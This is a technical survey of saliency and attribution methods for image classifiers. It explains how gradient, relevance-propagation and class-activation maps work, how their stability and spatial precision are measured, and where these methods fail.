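# Stability and Spatial Precision of Saliency and Attribution Methods for Vision Models

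## What an attribution map claims, and what stability and spatial precision mean

An attribution map is a heat map that shows which parts of an image mattered to one output of a vision model. Many people call it a saliency map, a term vision research already used for maps of where people look first. An attribution map describes the model rather than human attention, so it can be correct even when it marks something no person would glance at.

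The model is usually an image classifier, which takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually return 1,000 scores. These raw scores, or logits, have no fixed scale. A final softmax step turns them into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores for this reason.

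Suppose a classifier scores "dog" highest for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. An attribution method takes the trained classifier, the photograph and the class "dog", and computes an importance score for each pixel or region. Colouring the high scores red produces a heat map. If the dog has a frisbee in its mouth, the map for "frisbee" should look different from the map for "dog", even though the photograph is the same.

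A high attribution score can mean two different things, even in a simple linear model. Let the dog score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels. Each weight wᵢ is the change in the dog score per unit of brightness, and each product wᵢxᵢ is the amount that pixel added to the dog score for this image. A black pixel (x₁ = 0) with a large weight added nothing, but brightening it would change the dog score a great deal.

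Deep networks are not linear, and attribution methods approximate one interpretation of attribution or another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heat maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. A classifier would violate this assumption if its dog score were high whenever the image contained a muzzle or a tail. In an image with both, covering either one alone would leave the score unchanged but covering both would lower it sharply, an interaction that a single number per pixel does not describe well.

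### What people use the maps for

Developers mostly want attribution maps to catch models that get the right answer from the wrong part of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes robust cues, such as the body of a car, from spurious ones, such as the highway behind it. Highways appear with cars in the training photographs but may be missing from other photographs of cars. Measuring accuracy on photographs similar to the training set cannot reveal that a model relies on the highway, because the highway predicts the right label there too.

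*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older design built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image features. Both did well on horses. The network's maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision markedly and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, which the maps had only suggested.

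The neural network used a shortcut too. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected maps for all twenty classes by hand, and found it only after clustering the maps by computer.

Medical classifiers are the other common application. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation methods to show that classifiers for COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a prototype whose map highlighted the letter "R", which marks the patient's right side. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, coarse maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works on a network's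 late layers, consistently marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer maps built from gradients let the researchers also pick out monitor wiring, tubing and printed annotations. A method's native resolution is the size of the grid on which it computes its scores, and if that grid is only a few cells across, the map will hardly show a shortcut as narrow as a wire.

### Four properties that come apart

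An attribution map needs more than one good quality to support a judgment about a model, and having one does not guarantee the others.

*Stability* is how little a map changes under a change that should not alter the explanation. *Spatial precision* is how closely the high scores coincide with the evidence region, the part of the image that the evaluator treats as the correct answer. *Faithfulness* is how well the map reflects what the model used, regardless of what a person would expect. *Plausibility* is how well the map matches what a person would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility for language models and complained that many researchers blur the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people drew. In vision,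 the human-drawn box or outline serves as those highlights, so a spatial precision score against human annotation primarily measures plausibility.

A uniform map is perfectly stable but carries no information. A good score against an object outline can also mislead, though less obviously. If the classifier in the example of the dog on the lawn learned to recognise grass, a map that marks the dog looks right and scores well against the dog's outline but is wrong about the model, while a map that marks the lawn is faithful and scores badly. The scores reverse if the lawn is used as the evidence region. In the horse example, scoring against horse outlines would have penalised the maps that exposed the source tag.

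Real methods show the same split in milder form. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods on eight networks, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The most stable method on that network was Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers. It scored 0.090 for how much its maps changed when the image was slightly altered, against 1.94 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But Rollout's maps were nearly flat, and their highest point fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, close to the 61% expected for a randomly chosen point. The highest point of Grad-CAM's maps fell inside the box in 93%.

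Improving one property also does not reliably improve another. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a training method that makes transformers' maps agree better under geometric changes. On ViT-B/16, it raised stability under mirror-flipping from 0.14 to 0.27. Spatial precision improved most for the attribution method used in training, but results were mixed for a gradient-based method.

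A map's usefulness to people is separate from its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. There is also evidence that faithful maps may not be useful. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), three common faithfulness measures were all poor predictors of whether a method helped people in practice.

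### Why every score rests on a stand-in

An attribution map can't be checked against a list of the pixels the model used, because nobody has such a list. Researchers can read every weight of a network and replay every step of its arithmetic, but pixels interact throughout that arithmetic, and no step yields a single importance score for each pixel. They therefore have to choose how to reduce the arithmetic to such scores, and attribution methods differ in that choice.

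Human judgment does not help establish whether a map is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge a map would not need it. They also reject human labels as a test of faithfulness, because these labels reflect what people think the model should do, while a map must also explain the model's mistakes.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins, each of which relies on an assumption. Scoring a map against the outline of the dog assumes that the model used the dog. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) points out that a low score may be due to a poor method or a flawed model, and that it is hard to tell which. Another approach is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the class score falls. This assumes that the model handles an image with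 missing pixels much as it handles an ordinary one. Researchers can also build artificial images in which they know what decides the label. That removes much of the guesswork, but Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that results on such images may not carry over to the real dataset that a user cares about.

The assumptions behind these stand-in measures matter because the measures do not all give the same answer. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) scored 17 methods with 20 measures, grouped by the property each measure was supposed to capture. For some methods, the measures within a group mostly agreed on the method's rank. For four others, including the simple method of covering patches of the image, they agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

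Text models have this problem too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, for much the same reason: the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

### Control maps

A score on a proxy measure means little without knowing how an uninformative map would score. A control map provides this comparison because it is made without using the model. It can be a uniform map, a random map, a blob in the centre or a drawing of the edges in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector with several attribution methods and found its output strikingly similar to some of theirs. An edge map of a dog photograph looks like a sensible explanation of the label "dog" because it traces the edges of the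 dog.

Controls also establish what score to expect by chance. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a random point lands in the object's box 61% of the time because the boxes are large. They also measured the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline; a random map gets 0.18. So a result near 0.5 is worse than chance on the box test but nearly three times the chance level on the outline test. A random point is too weak a control for the box test, and a central blob would be fairer. The boxes are mostly central, and Nishankar and colleagues note that any compact map weighted towards the centre will put its peak inside nearly every time.

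Removing pixels at random can score better on a deletion test than removing them in the order an attribution map gives. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which tests a classifier of leaf diseases, two Grad-CAM-type methods scored 0.356 and 0.340, while random removal scored 0.225. A lower score means that the prediction collapsed sooner. The paper attributes this result to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing a compact region leaves most of the informative texture in place. The maps did beat random ordering on the reverse test, which adds pixels back. Without the random control, the deletion score of 0.340 would have seemed to reflect only the quality of the maps, although it also depends a good deal on the shape of the removed region. Another test, in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), classifies only a crop around the top-scored pixels.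 It did not clearly separate random maps from real ones on any classifier except a vision transformer.

On stability, by contrast, no attribution method can beat the controls, because a uniform map and a central blob both get perfect scores. A stability score is useful only alongside evidence that the map carries information about the model.

### Stable under which change

The definition of stability relies on a judgment that the map should stay the same, and how safely one can make that judgment depends on what changed.

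The change may be to the image, such as faint noise, a shift in brightness, a crop or a flip. Evaluators usually require it to be prediction-preserving, meaning that the model still outputs the same top class. If the change moves the dog, the map should move with it, so the evaluator has to undo the flip or shift on the second map before comparing the two (realignment). Such tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. That is plausible for noise too faint to see. It is much less safe for a crop that removes half the lawn, because the classifier may still output "dog" but have switched from using the grass to using the fur, in which case a changed map would be correct.

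The change may instead be to the model, as when a team retrains the same network from a different random start. The matching assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reach them in the same way, and the horse classifiers are a good reason to doubt it. Both recognised horses, one from the animal and one from the tag, so a method that produced identical maps for the two would have been useless. Some changes to a model should also change the map. The randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and a method fails if its map stays the same.

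The last kind of change is in the method itself. Several methods add random noise or hide random patches and average the results, so two runs on the same photograph and model give different maps. Any difference between those maps is the method's own error, which makes this comparison the easiest to interpret. Differences caused by changed settings are harder to interpret. Some methods measure importance against a reference input, an "empty" image such as an all-black one, and changing that image from black to grey somewhat changes what is being measured. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts a result as instability of the method only when the same method with the same settings gives different orderings on different runs. Two methods that compute different quantities have no reason to agree.

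### A short history

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers in 2013, crediting a similar technique from 2010, and expected its bright pixels to "correspond to the object location in the image". They also entered the maps in an object-finding contest, so maps have been judged by whether they land on the object from the start. Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) recounts. Many refinements followed up to 2017, most of them meant to make the maps cleaner, and by Chaszczewicz's account their inventors compared them mainly by eye. SmoothGrad's inventors, who averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image, acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that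 some widely used methods gave nearly the same map whether or not the network had learned anything, and researchers also began to test the evaluation methods themselves. Large benchmarks followed in 2024. Klein and colleagues covered 7,560 combinations of method, measure, model and data; Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth compared 23 methods in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*; and *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* introduced a benchmark called Meta-Rank in response to restricted and inconsistent experimental conditions in earlier work. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues extended the comparison to newer kinds of transformer, and on some of these, methods that had done well on older networks fell below the random point.

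## How gradient and relevance-propagation methods work and fail

Gradient and relevance-propagation methods start from a class score and work back through the network to the pixels. They compute a value for every colour channel of every pixel, so their native resolution is a single pixel, though the individual values are not necessarily meaningful.

### The input gradient and saturation

The input gradient is the slope of the class score f with respect to each pixel value xᵢ:

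Mᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient is the deep-network counterpart of the weight wᵢ in a linear model. To compute it, the software runs the image forward through the network and then applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Most layers in an image classifier multiply their inputs by weights and then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. On the way back, each layer multiplies the gradient by the same weights and zeroes the entries of neurons that were inactive in the forward pass.

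The user chooses which output to explain and how to combine attributions across the three colour channels. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes the usual practice as summing the channels' absolute values, whereas *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) takes the absolute value of the sum. A pixel with attributions of +1 in red and −1 in green scores 2 under the first convention and 0 under the second.

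A gradient describes only what a tiny change would do, and this causes a failure called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the gradient is 0. The gradient map therefore gives the only input no importance, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Real classifiers saturate too. When Sturmfels and colleagues gradually faded a photograph in from a reference input, the Inception V4 network's score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

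Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, by analogy with the product wᵢxᵢ in a linear model. It adds no settings, but it does not fix saturation, because a pixel with zero gradient still scores zero. A pixel whose value is zero also scores zero, as in the linear model.

### Gradient shattering and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) identified a likely cause. They built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU neurons per layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and its values at neighboring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

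ReLUs make the gradients for different inputs less correlated as a network gets deeper. Each input activates a particular set of neurons, and the gradient is a sum over the paths that run only through active neurons. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both. Half of the neurons active for one input are then inactive for the other, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients falls at this rate, to below 0.001 after ten layers. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add each block's input to its output. When they also use batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, the correlation between gradients falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L.

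The proof applies to random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. The assumption about shared neurons holds only on average, and a photograph and a barely altered copy probably share more neurons than the average pair of inputs. The theory explains why a small change to an image can alter its gradient map, but doesn't predict how much the map will change in a trained classifier. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues note in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* that, under this theory, a noisy map may reflect the model rather than a fault in the method.

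SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*, averages the speckle away:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each of n copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Kowsar and colleagues use 25 copies and σ = 0.15. If the erratic part of the gradient were independent from copy to copy, averaging 25 maps would shrink it to a fifth of its size and preserve what the maps have in common.

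The drawback is that the map now describes the average slope in a neighbourhood of the image, with σ setting the neighbourhood's size. Averaging does not fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. In the one-input example at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.15 almost never produces a copy below 1, so the average slope is still 0.

SmoothGrad's noise can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range, where the network's gradients are largely irrelevant to photographs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these samples, up to about 12.6% in one experiment, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. In the version Mucsányi and colleagues describe, every noisy copy stays within the valid range.

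Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also sharpened the maps, and that combining it with SmoothGrad worked better than either technique alone. SmoothGrad's benefit depends on the network. When Kowsar and colleagues ranked eleven attribution methods on six measures, SmoothGrad came first for ResNet-50 on medical images of the eye, but last overall for ViT-Base, a vision transformer.

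### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. It adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the user picks a reference, often a black image, and blends it into the photograph in m equal steps. The software computes the gradient at each blend and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value in the photograph minus its value in the reference.

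In the saturated example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This agreement is an instance of *completeness*, the property that the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Users can therefore check whether they took enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the two within 5% of each other. Kowsar and colleagues use 50 steps, and Sturmfels and colleagues use 500. The check detects only arithmetic errors, not a badly chosen reference, because completeness holds for any reference.

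Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to receive the same maps. They also claimed that only Integrated Gradients satisfies all their axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four repaired sets of axioms.

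Even a sound proof that only one method satisfies a set of axioms leaves open which axioms to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the reference to the input. The Shapley method gives each input ½ because it averages over every order of switching the inputs from their reference values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

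### Choosing the reference input

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's attribution by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so a pixel that matches the reference gets no credit. With a black reference, this happens to black pixels no matter how much the network relied on them, and a white reference has the same problem with white pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues show the effect of a black reference on a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. They compare several alternative references, each of which implies a different definition of a missing pixel.

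| Reference input | Meaning of "missing" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | The pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The most distant valid image | The pixel is as far as possible from its real value | The reference still contains much information about the image |
| A blurred copy | The fine detail is gone | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
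| Random noise | The pixel has a random value | Chance matches leave gaps unless the user averages many references |
| Training photographs | The pixel comes from another real image | The average needs more samples to settle |

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to rank these reference images by deleting the top-scored pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images, but they did not name a best one. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred reference did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring, which suggests that a test can favour a reference that resembles its deletion method. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map's scores, every reference did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise.

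Using training photographs as baselines avoids blindness to a particular colour, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often leads the method to give too much importance to irrelevant background. Someone investigating whether a classifier uses the lawn or the dog could easily mistake this error for evidence that the classifier uses the lawn.

Another option is to change the path. A straight path brightens all pixels at the same rate, so it passes through faded images unlike any photograph, and the gradients there can add noise to the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) chooses the path as it goes and reveals the least important pixels first. In the paper's flower-pot example, this leaves less noise outside the pot. However, the attribution depends on the path, so users also need to report which path they used.

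### The input-shift test

Two networks can give identical outputs for the same images and still receive different saliency maps. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They kept all the weights and changed only the first-layer biases, from b to b − wᵀm, where m is the shift. This cancels the shift exactly, so every neuron responds to a digit as before, and both networks have an accuracy of 98.3%.

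The input gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0 in one network's input, while in the other's they have the values 0 and −1. If the gradient at a pixel is g, a pixel in a white stroke scores g in the first network and 0 in the second, and a pixel in the black background scores 0 and −g. The attribution therefore moves from the strokes to the background, even though both networks use the digit in exactly the same way.

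Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the reference but failed with an array of zeros. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. Integrated Gradients then failed with every reference they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

For Integrated Gradients, the test reveals an avoidable mistake, which is using an array of zeros as the reference for both networks. That array is a black image for one network and a white image for the other, so the two maps measure contributions relative to different images. If the user applies the same shift to the reference as to the photograph, the difference x − x′ and all the gradients along the path stay the same, and so does the map. This works for the checkerboard too. The choice of reference matters in practice because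 many pipelines subtract an average colour before a photograph enters the network, which makes an array of zeros a mid-toned image rather than a black one. Gradient times input has no reference to correct, so its maps always depend on which colour the pipeline encodes as zero.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014), changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient if the neuron was active, while the older DeconvNet method passes it only if the gradient is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. The user chooses only which output to explain, and the resulting maps are much crisper than plain gradient maps.

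In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why some of these visualizations are crisp. They analysed a network with random weights: one layer of small filters that slide over the image, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. On any small patch of the image, the active filters are those that correlate positively with the patch. About half of them feed the class score through a positive weight and half through a negative one. The ordinary gradient adds the filters with positive weights and subtracts those with negative weights, which produces noise.

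Guided Backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights. The remaining random filters all correlate positively with the image patch, so the sum of enough of them approximates the patch, up to scale. Repeating this for every patch reconstructs the image. The choice of class only affects which filters remain, and that makes almost no difference when there are many. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, on the order of 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

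In a trained network, by contrast, filters respond only to certain kinds of patch. The ReLU removes patches that no filter responds to, so the map recovers only part of the image. The map therefore contains some information about the network, but very little about the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, using several randomly chosen classes in a trained VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The gradient maps changed greatly from class to class, while the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Because Guided Backpropagation redraws the cat with sharp edges in the right place, its map looks spatially precise even when it is supposed to explain another class.

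### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity, called relevance, and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then among those in the layer below, until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule gives lower neuron j the relevance

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢⱼhⱼ / Σₖ wᵢₖhₖ) Rᵢ

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wᵢⱼ is its weight into upper neuron i, and Rᵢ is the relevance that neuron i has to pass down. Each lower neuron gets a share in proportion to what it contributed.

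The main setting in relevance propagation is the rule for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and −1 from two neurons below. The basic rule passes down 3 and −1. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions and passes down 2 and 0. The αβ rule weights the positive and negative parts separately. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, it passes down 4 and −2. All three rules preserve the total of 2, so conservation of relevance is not a reason to choose one over another.

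Sixt and colleagues note that in networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP's basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. It therefore has the same problem with saturation. Kindermans and colleagues also found that LRP failed their input-shift test.

LRP can also violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks that compute the same function:

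f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. Suppose the rule divides relevance only among the inputs, with no share for the constant −1. In f the inputs contribute 3 and −1, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g they contribute 2 and −1, and their scores are the same as their contributions, so moving the constant from one layer to another changes the map.

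A more serious problem with the z⁺ rule is that its relevance maps can stop depending on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues traced this to the rule multiplying the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix whose output points in the same direction whatever the input.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose all the relevance for "dog" starts on the first of two neurons and all the relevance for "frisbee" starts on the second. In every layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. After one layer, dog's relevance is split 70 to 30 and frisbee's 40 to 60. After four layers, the splits are 57.5 to 42.5 and 56.7 to 43.3, so the two maps are nearly identical. Negative entries can prevent this because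 they allow relevance to cancel.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. For the affected methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class were nearly identical, with a structural similarity very close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected methods' maps also changed little when random numbers replaced the later layers' weights. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 was among the affected methods despite its negative entries. Much larger values of α and β avoided the effect but gave noisy maps.

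### Replies and newer rules

DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed every test by Sixt and colleagues. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and propagates the differences backward. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other during propagation. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the class, which is good evidence for their explanation. DeepLIFT still depends on its reference, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it violates implementation invariance.

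Other researchers changed some of LRP's rules. Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 this made the maps respond to the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that choosing a different class mostly brightened or dimmed whole regions and left the fine detail unchanged. Composite LRP did not fix the problem on ResNet-50. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This highlights the small differences between the two maps but does not restore the information lost in the lower layers.

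Another reply is that critics misread the maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backward rules show the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input, and notes that such methods have helped find spurious correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly traces failures in general to questions that the methods were not designed to answer. This is a fair account of saturation and reference inputs, but it is less convincing for a map that barely changes with the class, because most users want to know why the model predicted "dog" and not "frisbee". Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps may be good enough when only local detail matters, as with signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

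Vision transformers need further rules because LRP's basic rule assumes fixed weights, whereas attention layers compute their weights from the image. AttnLRP (2024) extends the rules to these layers. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) apply it to vision transformers, in which each token is a vector that represents one image patch. They get a score for each channel of each token. Where they need a single score per token, they combine the channels into one unsigned number. These combined scores are per patch rather than per pixel, and they no longer distinguish evidence for from evidence against.

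For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues' Sharing Ratio Decomposition treats all channels at one position in a layer as a single vector. Each position in the layer below gets a share according to how closely its contribution aligns with that vector. Chaining these shares gives a pixel map for every position in the last convolutional layer. The final map is a weighted sum of these pixel maps, with weights that favour positions that support the chosen class more than they support the average class.

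Kim and colleagues report that the method has better fidelity and robustness than those they compared it with. But it uses the same pixel maps for every class and changes only their weights. Although the maps show detail at the level of single pixels, the method can separate two classes only as finely as the last layer's grid, which is 7 × 7 on ResNet-50.

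## How class-activation, attention and masking methods work and fail

A convolutional network reduces an image's resolution as it processes the image. ResNet-50 turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Class-activation methods compute their scores on this small grid instead of tracing them back to the pixels. They avoid most of the speckle of gradient maps because the gradient passes through only the last part of the network, but they lose fine detail.

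### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in a particular way. Such a network averages each feature map into one number, a step called global average pooling, and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

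Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells, and wₖ is the weight of map k for the chosen class. Swapping the two sums gives the attribution map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Apart from any constant term, the class score is the average of the values in M. Each cell (i, j) therefore contributes M(i, j)/Z to the score, or 1/49 of its value if the grid is 7 × 7.

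Many networks end differently, and Zhou and colleagues had to replace their last layers and retrain them, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by using gradients in place of the weights. To explain "dog", the software runs the photograph through the network and keeps the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It computes the gradient of the raw dog score y with respect to every cell of every map, then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map:

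αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they are likely to belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step sometimes marked more than the chosen class. The drawback is that a map for "dog" then shows a cat that lowered the dog score the same way it shows a blank wall. Most software also rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so the map for a class to which the network gave almost no probability can be as bright red as the map for the predicted class.

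The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image. On ResNet-50, this stretches a 7 × 7 grid of scores over 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a 32 × 32 square. The blobs in published Grad-CAM figures look smooth because bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring cells, not because of anything in the network.

A finer grid seems to improve localization. GoogLeNet has a 7 × 7 grid. When Zhou and colleagues used its maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 49.3%, counting a success if any of five guesses was right. They then removed some late layers to get a 14 × 14 grid and added a convolutional layer. The error rate fell to 43.0%, even though the altered network was slightly worse at classification. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, but the extra layer and the retraining may also have contributed.

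### What averaging the gradients hides

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, although the network may use different parts of the map in different ways. Suppose a feature map has activations (1, 1) at two places and the gradients of the dog score there are (3, −1). The mean gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 1) and marks both places equally, even though the second place counted against "dog".

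Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j))

In the example this gives (3, −1) before the negative value becomes zero. If a single dense layer follows the feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights. The products 3 and −1 are then terms that the network sums to get the class score. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that HiResCAM marks only cells that raised the score. The proof does not cover networks with several dense layers at the end, such as VGG-16, or maps from earlier layers.

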